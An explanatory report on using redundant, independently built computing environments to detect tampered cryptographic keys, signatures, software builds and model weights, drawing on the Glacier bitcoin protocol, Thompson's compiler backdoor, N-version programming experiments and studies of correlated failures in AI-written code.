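# Redundant independent computation as a check for tampered keys, signatures, software and trained models

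## How the check works

Redundant independent computation checks a computer's output by repeating the computation on a second computer, built and supplied separately, and comparing the two results. It suits outputs that look normal even after tampering, such as cryptographic keys, digital signatures, program files and the weights of trained AI models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

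Storing bitcoins safely is a simple example. Anyone who knows the private key to a sum of bitcoins, a very large secret number, can spend them. An owner who plans to leave a large sum untouched for years buys two new laptops from different makers and never connects either to a network. The owner rolls 62 dice and types the same 62 numbers into both laptops, and each laptop turns them into a private key. The owner then compares the two keys character by character and deposits money only if they are identical. Glacier's *Generate Cold Storage Data*, part of a volunteer project's instructions for storing bitcoins offline, gives the full procedure, which also mixes random data from a second source with the dice rolls.

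The second laptop guards against malware that replaces the key on the screen with one the malware's author can guess. The author can then empty the account without stealing the key. Glacier's *Protocol Overview* calls the replacement key "flawed data". A guessable key looks like any other, so an owner with one laptop has nothing to compare it with. With two laptops, the flawed key won't match the key on the other screen unless both laptops have been tampered with in the same way.

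### The basic terms

A key's entropy is its unpredictability, measured in bits, and the higher it is, the harder the key is to guess. With n bits, an attacker has about 2^n equally likely values to search, so each extra bit doubles the search. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker can try 2^40 values in 18 minutes but needs about 150,000 years to try 2^72. One roll of a fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, so 62 rolls give about 160. Glacier's *Design Document* (2017) uses that figure because a Bitcoin address was a 160-bit value, so more entropy would not have made the coins safer.

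Programs commonly derive all the random values they need from one starting value, the seed. A Bitcoin wallet can derive all its keys from a seed, and a training run can use one to derive its random choices, such as the order of the training data.

The check works only if the computation is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. If each laptop drew its own random numbers, two untampered laptops would show different keys, and the owner would learn nothing by comparing them. The owner therefore enters the dice rolls into both machines by hand. A program can use random numbers internally and still be deterministic if it lets the user set the seed, as the software security researcher David A. Wheeler points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. He also gives an easy preliminary test, which is to run the program twice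 on one machine with the same input and settings and compare the results. If they differ, a difference between two machines is not evidence of tampering.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The *hash function* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, says that an approved hash function must produce hashes of a fixed length and make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. Two people can therefore compare multi-gigabyte programs by reading a few dozen characters to each other over the phone.

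A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the corresponding public key can verify the signature, which, according to the definitions in NIST's *digital signature* entry, shows where the message came from and that nobody has altered it. Some schemes, including the ECDSA scheme used in Bitcoin, also compute each signature from a nonce, a number used only once. The nonce must stay secret because anyone who learns it can calculate the private key from the signature. A tampered device can choose nonces that its maker can predict. All its signatures will still verify, but the maker will be able to calculate the private key from any one of them.

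In this report, the artefact is the output that needs protection: a key, a signature, a program file or a set of model weights. The environment is everything that carries out the computation, including the hardware, firmware, operating system, tools and the person operating them. The input is the source code, data, settings and random values that the computation starts from. Two outputs match if they are identical bit for bit, which people usually check by comparing hashes.

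### Why inspection is not enough

Closely examining one machine can miss tampering, although it would be cheaper than buying two. Ken Thompson (1984) showed why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code that people write and read into the binary file that a machine runs. Thompson altered the Unix C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login command, the resulting program accepted either the user's own password or one known to Thompson.

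Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted that quickly, so he added a second alteration. When the compiler compiled its own source, this one inserted both alterations into the new compiler. After compiling this version once and installing the binary, he could delete both alterations from the source, and each new compiler built from the clean source would still contain the backdoor.

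Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system. In *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the security writer Bruce Schneier dates the discovery to Paul Karger and Roger Schell in 1974. Schneier adds that in Thompson's demonstration the compiler had also tampered with the disassembler, a tool for examining binaries, so the victim found no sign of the attack in the binary either.

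Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects a user from an untrusted compiler. He said the same of assemblers, loaders and processor microcode, where a planted bug would be even harder to find. Every inspection uses tools, and an attacker may already have tampered with them. A second environment avoids this problem as long as the attacker has not tampered with it too. Wheeler's test for compilers uses this principle. It recompiles a compiler's source by way of a different compiler and compares the resulting binary with the suspect one.

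### The procedure

The same four steps apply to any artefact.

1. **Fix the inputs and record them.** The record has to include the settings and tool versions as well as the obvious data. Whatever it leaves open, such as a timestamp that a compiler writes into its output, can produce a difference that has nothing to do with tampering.
2. **Run the computation in each environment separately.** Nothing should pass from one environment to the other apart from the recorded inputs. Glacier's design goes as far as using two different computers to prepare the USB drives for the two laptops, since one infected computer could otherwise infect both.
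3. **Compare before using the artefact.** A mismatch is of little help to an owner who has already sent money to the address, or to a company whose customers have already installed the program.
4. **Stop on a mismatch.** Two differing outputs show that something is wrong but not which of them is wrong, and choosing the more plausible-looking one throws the check away. The cause may be innocent. Glacier has its users look first for typing errors in the dice rolls, and start again from the beginning if typing errors do not explain the difference.

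The difficulty of the steps depends mostly on how hard it is to make the computation deterministic. For a key, this takes almost no effort once the random values come from outside. For software, it takes deliberate work, and programmers call the result a reproducible build, meaning that the same source and tools always produce identical files. A training run is harder still to make deterministic, and it takes too long to repeat routinely. The trainer (the party that trains the model) therefore saves checkpoints, which are copies of the full training state at given steps, and an auditor can repeat the training between two of them.

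### When a match is false

Suppose two environments run the same computation, and call an environment "compromised" if tampering or a flaw has changed its output. There are four possibilities.

| Environments | Outputs | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Both correct | Match, and the artefact is correct |
| One compromised | One correct, one wrong | Mismatch |
| Both compromised differently | Two different wrong outputs | Mismatch |
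| Both compromised alike | The same wrong output twice | False match |

Only the last row deceives anyone, because a false match requires both environments to give the same wrong output. Here c is the correct output, and a and b are the outputs of the two environments. If at least one environment is honest, say the second, then b = c, so a match means that a = c as well. If both are wrong but give different outputs, there is no match. With any number of environments, a match among all of them is trustworthy if at least one is honest, even if nobody knows which one. Schneier stresses that in Wheeler's test the second compiler may itself be malicious, provided that it is not malicious in the same way as the first.

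Two unrelated faults could produce the same wrong output by accident. The chance is negligible for a 256-bit key but considerable for a computation that outputs only "yes" or "no", so the check works best on long outputs that depend on every earlier step of the computation.

The last row covers a shared compromise, in which one act of tampering or one flaw affects every environment in the same way. How likely this is depends on what the environments have in common. Glacier calls an identical attack on two factory-new laptops from different makers "exceptionally unlikely", which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Its design document says that several makers may use the same vulnerable chip. Both laptops also run the same software, and Glacier lists using different software on each as one improvement a more cautious user could make.

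The table leaves out tampering that does not change the output. A laptop that computes the right key but also leaks it by radio will pass every comparison. Glacier relies on keeping both machines permanently isolated to guard against such theft.

### What a match establishes

A match shows that the agreed computation produces this artefact from the agreed inputs, unless all the environments are wrong in the same way. It does not show that the inputs were good or that the computation was worth agreeing on, as a costly failure in 2026 demonstrated.

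Coldcard is a hardware wallet, a small device that generates and protects Bitcoin keys. From March 2021, a mistake in assembling its firmware caused new seeds to be generated with random values from a general-purpose software generator instead of the intended hardware generator. *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026), by the manufacturer, Coinkite, estimates the effective search at about 40 bits on the older models and about 72 bits on later ones, compared with a target of 128. The seeds looked normal. Fortune (2026) explained that thieves could run the same process on their own computers, guess recovery phrases and see which ones opened real wallets, without touching a device.

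If a Coldcard owner had copied such a seed to a second, honest computer and derived the keys again, they would have matched, because the derivation was right and only the seed was poor. Having two parties compile the firmware from its published source with the same settings would not have helped either, since both files would have contained the mistake. The thieves were themselves repeating a computation in another environment. *Predictable RNG fallback and 32-bit reseed in COLDCARD firmware*, an analysis by engineers at the payments company Block, notes that wallet generation on the older models is deterministic for anyone who knows the device's identifier, its timer state and the history of calls to the generator. Anyone with the same inputs can reproduce a key, so the inputs must be secret and unpredictable as well as identical in each computation. Coinkite's *Coldcard Security Advisory*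 (2026) accordingly exempted owners who had mixed in at least 50 fair and private dice rolls, which contribute about 129 bits of entropy regardless of what the device does.

Finding flaws in the method itself is a matter for review, which can also miss them. Coldcard's source was public. Coinkite's reviewers had confirmed that the firmware contained the right generator, but not that seed generation used it, and a check with a leading AI model a few weeks before the thefts found nothing serious. A careful operator therefore needs both review and comparison. Comparison can expose Thompson's backdoor, which reading the source cannot reveal, but the Coldcard mistake was in the method, so it was a matter for review. Wheeler likewise claims only that if a compiler passes his test, people can judge it by its source, which somebody still has to read.

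### Comparing, voting and splitting

Engineers also use several machines at once for two other purposes, and it is easy to credit one arrangement with the benefits of another.

Majority voting is meant to keep a system running when a part fails. Three computers do the same calculation, and the system acts on any result that at least two of them produce. This makes sense for an aircraft's flight controls, where stopping is dangerous, but it protects against tampering less well than comparison does. If two of three environments have the same backdoor, comparing all three shows a mismatch and the work stops, while a vote accepts the backdoored result. With n environments, a comparison fails only if all n are compromised in the same way, while a vote can fail once more than half are. The drawback of comparison is lower availability, because anyone who can corrupt a single environment can stop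 the work.

Splitting a secret is meant to ensure that no device holds all of it. For example, suppose the key is 7, chosen from the numbers 0 to 10. One device gets a random number from the same range, say 10. The other gets 8, because 10 + 8 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. Each share alone is a random number that reveals nothing about the key, but the two together give the key. In 1979, Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented more flexible versions, in which any t of n shares are enough to recover the secret. These versions address a problem that LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* describes, which is that keeping more copies of a key makes it harder to lose but easier to steal. Later threshold schemes let devices use a key jointly, and according to Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), they can still meet their security goals even if some number f of the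 n components are compromised.

In the opening case, each of the two laptops holds the entire key, so a thief has two places to steal it from instead of one. Splitting the key into shares avoids this, but it does not show that the key is strong. If a single tampered device generates a weak key and then splits it, the shares will still combine correctly into that weak key.

Bitcoin users often spread control in another way, with a multisignature wallet. It has several complete keys on separate devices and requires a set number of them for any payment. This also fails when the devices share a flaw. *Towards new self custody best practices* (2026), a forum post written after the Coldcard thefts, reports that some owners had used Coldcards for two of their signers and so lost the advantage of having two. It recommends buying from different vendors, but adds that the leading brands all rely on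 the same cryptographic library for signing.

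## Choosing environments that are unlikely to share a compromise

Two laptops from different makers may still contain the same chip or run the same cryptographic library. Even a small overlap like this removes most of the protection that a second environment seems to add.

Suppose each of two environments has a 1% chance of being compromised. If they are independent, meaning that a compromise of one doesn't change the chance that the other is compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With a third such environment, the chance that all three are compromised is 1 in a million.

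Now suppose that 0.2 points of that 1% come from a cause that affects every environment at once, such as a backdoored library that all of them load. Let s = 0.002 be the chance of the shared cause, and let q be the chance that an environment falls to some cause of its own. To keep each environment's total at 1%, q has to be about 0.008. All n environments are compromised if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not occur and each of them falls separately:

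P(all n compromised) = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

| Environments | All compromised, if independent | All compromised, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.206% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.200% |

Two environments now fail together about twenty times as often as the independent calculation predicts, and the third adds almost no protection. Better security on each machine also helps little. Halving q lowers the figure for two environments from 0.206% to 0.202%, whereas halving s lowers it to 0.106%. An operator who can afford only one improvement should spend the money on something the environments share.

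The shared cause matters even more for a check that compares outputs. Environments compromised in different ways produce different outputs, so nearly all the risk of a false match comes from s.

### Why separate work does not guarantee separate failures

Engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that, contrary to what the method's advocates expected, programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

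Their argument starts from a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of that population whose programs would get x wrong. An easy input has a θ near 0, and an input that catches out half the profession has a θ of 0.5. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use, E[θ], is the failure rate of a typical program. Now pick two programmers at random. On a given input, both of their programs fail with probability θ(x)², because the two picks are independent. Averaging over all inputs gives

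P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The squared mean is the figure that independence would give. The variance in difficulty across inputs is added to that figure. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate this with two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time. But the probability that both show tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected of independent coins. The coins are correlated because both depend on the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

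The gap can be much larger for rare failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and only 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs, which are one in 100,000. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Two programs from this population both fail on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times the rate expected if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with 5 if failures were independent.

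The 1% example follows the same formula, with states of the world in place of inputs. In 0.2% of cases the shared cause makes θ equal to 1, and otherwise θ is about 0.008. The squared mean is 0.01% and the variance is 0.196%, which add up to the 0.206% in the table. Adding environments cannot remove the cases where θ is 1, because the shared cause then compromises all of them.

Adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a larger panel of them is more likely to have a wrong majority. A comparison that requires every output to agree cannot get worse in this way, though extra versions can stop improving it.

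Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to versions developed by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. It can be zero, or even negative if one method is strong where the other is weak. Someone choosing a second environment should therefore look for one that fails in different places from the first, even if it is no more reliable overall.

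### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out mistakes that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

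Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment and its successors, gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently.

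About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. Working at separate universities did not prevent shared faults, since all the common faults in their preliminary analysis appeared at both. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

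Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance test too small and the problem too simple to allow real diversity. They also said that UCLA's own experiments had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had found no evidence that UCLA had tested whether failures were statistically independent. Counting identical faults does not test this, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both programs fail on the same input. They added that the programs in one UCLA study had failed on 27% of tests, compared with 0.07% for theirs, though they granted that the UCLA tests may have been harder.

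The most telling evidence came from a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson say that a team including John Kelly, one of their critics, collected the same kind of data there and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

Mark Joseph, another of the critics, raised an objection that does matter for comparing outputs, which is that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the coinciding errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. That is true where stopping is dangerous, but some systems can stop safely. In the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by more than a set amount. Swedish railway signals turned red when their programs disagreed. An operator who wants to avoid using a tampered key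 can also stop safely, so Joseph's narrower definition of failure is the right one here, and the 1,255 joint failures are an upper limit on false matches.

The size of the benefit remains uncertain. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described fault correlation as "debatable" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), and Lyu had been among the critics. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini take a position that fits all this evidence in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the theory. They argue that diversity clearly brings some improvement, but that failures cannot be assumed to be independent and their actual dependence is hard to measure.

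### How an attacker differs from a bug

Eckhardt and Lee average θ over the inputs that occur in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for the one input or component with the highest θ and use only that. An attacker can also keep a backdoor dormant during tests and make two compromised environments give the same wrong output, which accidental faults rarely do.

An attacker's interest in an owner is a shared cause of compromise, because it puts all of that owner's environments at risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one owner in ten is a target, that each of a target's environments has a 10% chance of compromise, and that other owners' environments are at no risk. The average chance per environment is still 1%. But even if the two break-ins have nothing else in common, the chance that both of an owner's environments are compromised is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected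 under independence.

A probability can express a defender's uncertainty about a deliberate attack, even if the attacker knows exactly what will happen. Some security specialists doubt that probabilities apply to such attacks. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) compares this doubt to an older claim that software failures are "systematic" and so cannot be treated probabilistically, and argues that both mistake the nature of the uncertainty. The defender's probability is a judgement, however, and even a million tests could not measure it.

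Wheeler points out that an attacker has to subvert every compiler involved to defeat his compiler test, while the defender can choose the extra ones after the attack. The defender has the same advantage with a laptop picked from a shop shelf on the day of use. Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna (2022), who adapt redundancy schemes for accidental faults to deliberate intrusions, combine diversity with "rejuvenation phases". Periodically restoring each environment to a clean state makes it harder for an attacker to compromise them one by one.

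### An environment layer by layer

To find shared causes, an operator can list the layers of both environments side by side and look for matching entries. The costs below are rough estimates for ordinary computers.

| Layer | What can vary | Cost | What usually stays common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Processors from different designers, preferably with different instruction sets | Low for small machines, high for servers | Licensed circuit blocks, separate security chips |
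| Chip factory | Chips from different manufacturers | High, and hard to confirm | A few large factories |
| Firmware | Different board makers, or open-source firmware on one machine | Moderate, needs expertise | Base code from a few specialist suppliers |
| Operating system | Linux on one machine, BSD or Windows on the other | Low to moderate | Drivers and open-source components |
| Libraries | A second implementation of the critical function | Moderate, but falling | The most popular cryptographic libraries |
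| Tools | Different compilers, from different download sources | Low | Standard libraries, build scripts |
| Cloud account | Two providers, or one provider and an owned machine | Low to moderate | The administrator, the billing account |
| Credentials | Separate passwords, hardware tokens and recovery addresses | Low | Single sign-on, one password manager |
| Supplier | Purchases from different shops at different times | Low | Distributors and couriers |
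| Staff | Different people without a common manager | High over time | Whoever wrote the instructions |

Chips are the hardest layer to judge. Comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, and Wheeler notes that companies that license circuit blocks typically forbid chip designers and manufacturers from seeing what is inside them. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a processor backdoor that needs as little as one extra logic gate and that a single factory employee could plant. X-ray methods may one day let designers check a finished chip against its plans, but buyers cannot rely on them yet. A buyer can instead use two unrelated designs, so that an attacker would need two different backdoors that cause the same wrong output.

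Firmware runs before the operating system and can alter whatever loads afterwards. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove firmware tampering. Two PC brands may well buy their base firmware from the same supplier. A single-board computer usually differs from a laptop in both processor design and firmware, and it costs less than a second laptop.

Running the same program on two machines, as Glacier's users do, exposes tampering with either machine but not a flaw in the program. The xz backdoor of 2024, which arrived in a compression library's official release files, would have reached both machines. Using a second implementation can also expose flaws in the program, but it takes more work. Changing compilers takes less. In Wheeler's test, the extra compiler can be slow, lack features and even produce code for another type of processor, as long as it can compile the program in question.

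Accounts and credentials are the easiest things to separate, but people can easily forget to do it. If two servers in different countries belong to one cloud account, a thief with the administrator's password controls both. SolarWinds separated its build environments after attackers tampered with its software.

Distrust's *Threat Model* (2024) sets a demanding standard for staff and hardware. It describes a system for protecting valuable keys and assumes that at least one team member is always compromised. Different parties, such as the IT department and the infrastructure team, each build the software and compare hashes. To resist better-funded attackers, Distrust adds sites hours of travel apart with independent staff, and each site repeats the checks without trusting the others. To resist a state, it requires two unrelated hardware supply chains and two implementations of the signing logic,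 for example a Rust program on a RISC-V processor and a C program on a PowerPC one, and releases a result only if both produce it. Few operators need all of this, and even among those that do, one person often writes the instructions that both teams follow, so a mistake in them affects everyone.

Variety can also make uncompromised environments produce different results. In an earlier experiment with the radar problem, different orders of calculation produced small rounding differences that looked like failures. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision. This solved the problem but gave every program a common component, whose limited precision was part of why comparing cosines went wrong.

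### AI accelerators

The choice is narrowest for AI accelerators, the chips that train large models. Nvidia dominates the market, and the main alternatives come from AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Google and Amazon offer theirs mostly through their own clouds. Chips from different designers often come from the same manufacturer, because TSMC in Taiwan has long made the leading chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

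The software closest to the chips is somewhat more varied than the frameworks that run on top of it. Nvidia's chips use its CUDA software, AMD's use ROCm, and Google's rely on a compiler called XLA. Most training code uses either the PyTorch or the JAX framework. A flaw in PyTorch could affect runs on Nvidia and AMD chips in the same way.

Accelerators of different designs also tend to add numbers in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences grow during training. An auditor who wants a bit-for-bit match will therefore usually need the same type of accelerator as the trainer, and the two will share its design, factory and low-level software. The auditor can still use a different cloud provider, host processor, credentials and staff, and can buy the chips through a different supplier. These measures protect against an intruder at one data centre but not against a backdoor in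 the accelerator.

### Separate products with the same flaw

The ROCA weakness shows how far one flawed component can spread. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys, Svenda and colleagues, 2017) examined a library from the German chip maker Infineon that generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature scheme. An RSA private key consists of large prime numbers, and the library's method of constructing them lost much of their entropy. As a result, anyone with the public key could calculate the private one. For a 2048-bit key this took at most 100 years on a single processor core, and an attacker could divide the work among thousands of cores. The fault lay in how the library built the primes, so the attack worked even when the random-number generator was sound.

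Infineon had introduced the flawed library by 2012, and by 2017 it was in identity cards, passports, security tokens and the security chips of PCs. The researchers estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' disclosure page, lists Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu among the companies that issued fixes or guidance, and SecurityWeek reports that a line of Gemalto smart cards was also affected. A buyer who chose one HP computer and one Lenovo to avoid a shared flaw could have ended up with Infineon's library in both. Checking for security certification would not have helped, because devices containing the library had passed two of the main certification schemes.

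Two devices with this library, given the same seed, would have produced the same weak key. A device with a different library would have produced a different key, but the mismatch would have indicated a flaw only if a standard fixed exactly how to derive the primes from the seed, because sound libraries can otherwise produce different keys too. Testing the keys directly was easier, since the weak ones had a pattern that a laptop could recognise in microseconds.

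Two members of the ROCA team also worked on *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli, Svenda and colleagues, 2017), which describes a device that spreads each key over more than a hundred off-the-shelf security chips. The chips generate and use the key jointly. Tolerance of backdoors rose exponentially with the number of chips, and the extra computation for decryption and signing was under 1%. The exponential gain requires the chips to have separate flaws. If they all had the same flaw, the chance of compromise could not fall below the chance of that flaw, just as it cannot fall below s in the 1% example.

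Fully separate hardware and software still run the same algorithm. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said that the public faced no immediate threat. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat".

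The two companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Two honest environments running an affected algorithm would therefore still match, however different their machines, just as they would with a weak Coldcard seed. Varying the mathematics does help. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different principles and do not share the weaknesses. A system that requires two signatures on every message, one from an older scheme and one from a post-quantum scheme, stays safe as long as either scheme is secure. However, this makes signatures longer and adds code to review.

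### Second implementations written by AI

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, so the method was limited to safety-critical systems. AI models have made extra versions cheap, and several recent experiments have tested whether programs written by different models fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Even among pairs written in different languages where both programs failed at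 least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Some others made errors when comparing angles with limited precision, much as four of the students had in the 1980s. Human and AI programmers evidently struggle with some of the same problems, so pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one does not guarantee that they will fail independently either.

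Ron and colleagues found that redundancy still helped when they tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern, in which voting removes mistakes that only one program makes but leaves failures on inputs that many programs are likely to get wrong.

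*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 contest-style problems, 12 models and five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, or 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which is where an attacker would look first. Most of the 12 models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

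It is unclear whether stronger models fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that their stronger models had more distinctive failures. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, models agreed on wrong answers more often if they were accurate, or if they shared a developer or base architecture. The results may be compatible, since the first is about failing on the same test and the second is about giving the same wrong answer.

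Giving the same wrong answer is worse for a comparison because it produces a false match. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A program can usually be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so the rate for code is probably lower, but the shared circle mistake shows that it is not zero.

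Buying models from different companies protects against a shared compromise less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes derive models from a common base and evaluate them on the same tests. Poisoned training data could also introduce the same flaw into models from several companies.

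A cheap second implementation is still worth having. If an attacker alters one program, an unaltered second program will disagree with it wherever the alteration changes the output, even if the two share ordinary bugs. The correlation figures matter for accidental errors, and the operator can make shared ones less likely. The second model should come from a different developer and see only the specification, because a model that reads the first program may copy its errors. Some of the money saved on programming should go into reviewing the specification, since a fault there can lead both models to make the same error. The operator also needs test answers from an outside source, such as the examples published with a cryptographic standard. Knight and Leveson objected to earlier experiments that treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, because such a test can miss errors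 that both versions share.

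## Generating a key on two separate machines

Glacier's design document describes a protocol for people who own at least $100,000 in bitcoin, expect to leave it alone for years and can follow instructions carefully but need not be experts. The protocol is not meant for anyone personally targeted by a sophisticated criminal group. The document gives a reason for almost every choice, including running the same software on both machines.

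### Preparing the laptops

The owner buys both laptops factory-sealed, removes their wireless cards and never connects them to a network. Malware could store a key and wait years for a connection, so the laptops can't be used for anything else afterwards.

The owner downloads the laptops' software on two ordinary computers, one for each laptop, checks its hashes against published ones and copies it to new USB drives. The laptops start up from these drives and run entirely in memory, which keeps the keys off their disks. Information leaves a laptop only in the owner's handwriting or as a QR code on the screen. Glacier bans printers because they run complex software and may store what they print.

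A hardware wallet would be much less work, and Glacier accepts such devices for moderate sums. It rejects them for large sums because the wallets of the time had to be plugged into an ordinary computer, and because a buyer can hardly verify that nobody tampered with the device at the factory or in the post.

### Dice and computer randomness

The owner rolls a casino die 62 times and writes down the results in order. One laptop produces a random number with /dev/random, the operating system's random-number generator, and the owner copies that number to the other laptop. Both laptops now have the same two inputs, the dice results and the random number.

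Each die roll gives 2.585 bits, so 62 rolls give the 160 bits that Glacier specifies, and 50 rolls give 129. A 12-word recovery phrase, from which many wallets can restore all their keys, encodes 128 bits, so 50 rolls are enough to generate one.

Ordinary dice are slightly biased. Glacier leaves open whether a thief could exploit this, and recommends casino dice to remove the doubt. The bias probably removes little randomness anyway. If a six came up 20% of the time instead of 16.7%, a thief's best first guess would be all sixes. Measured cautiously, by the chance that this guess is right, each roll would provide log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and sixty-two rolls would still give 144 bits.

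Careless recording does far more damage. Glacier warns that reading the dice in ascending order loses most of the entropy. If an owner sorted all 62 results, a thief would only have to guess how many ones, twos and so on there were, which leaves about 9.7 million possibilities, or 23 bits. A more likely mistake is to roll five dice at a time and sort each handful before reading it. Each handful then carries at most 8 bits instead of 12.9, so twelve handfuls give at most 96 bits instead of 155.

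The number from /dev/random protects against such mistakes. GlacierScript, the protocol's own short program, combines it with the dice rolls using XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If a bit from one source is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and is independent of the bit from the other source, the result is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. The combined value is therefore unpredictable as long as one of the two sources is, so the dice protect the owner if /dev/random has a flaw. Thieves had already used a flawed software generator to steal bitcoins before Glacier was designed.

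From this point on, the computation has to be deterministic. This limited Glacier's choice of software, because most wallet programs generate their own random numbers when they create a key. The popular wallet Electrum had recently dropped the option for users to supply their own entropy. Bitcoin Core, the standard Bitcoin software, can import a finished key but cannot make one from dice rolls, so GlacierScript makes the key.

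### Comparing keys and addresses

Each laptop shows the private keys and the deposit address. The owner compares the two laptops' results and stops if they differ. Glacier spreads control over several keys, so the owner repeats the dice rolls for each key and stores the resulting paper packets in different places.

According to the design document, it is enough to compare the first eight characters, the last eight and a few in the middle, because many people won't check a whole string even if told to. Each character of a hexadecimal hash represents 4 bits, so the two ends alone cover 64 bits. Three characters at each end would cover only 24 bits, and malware could quickly find a false value that matched the real one there.

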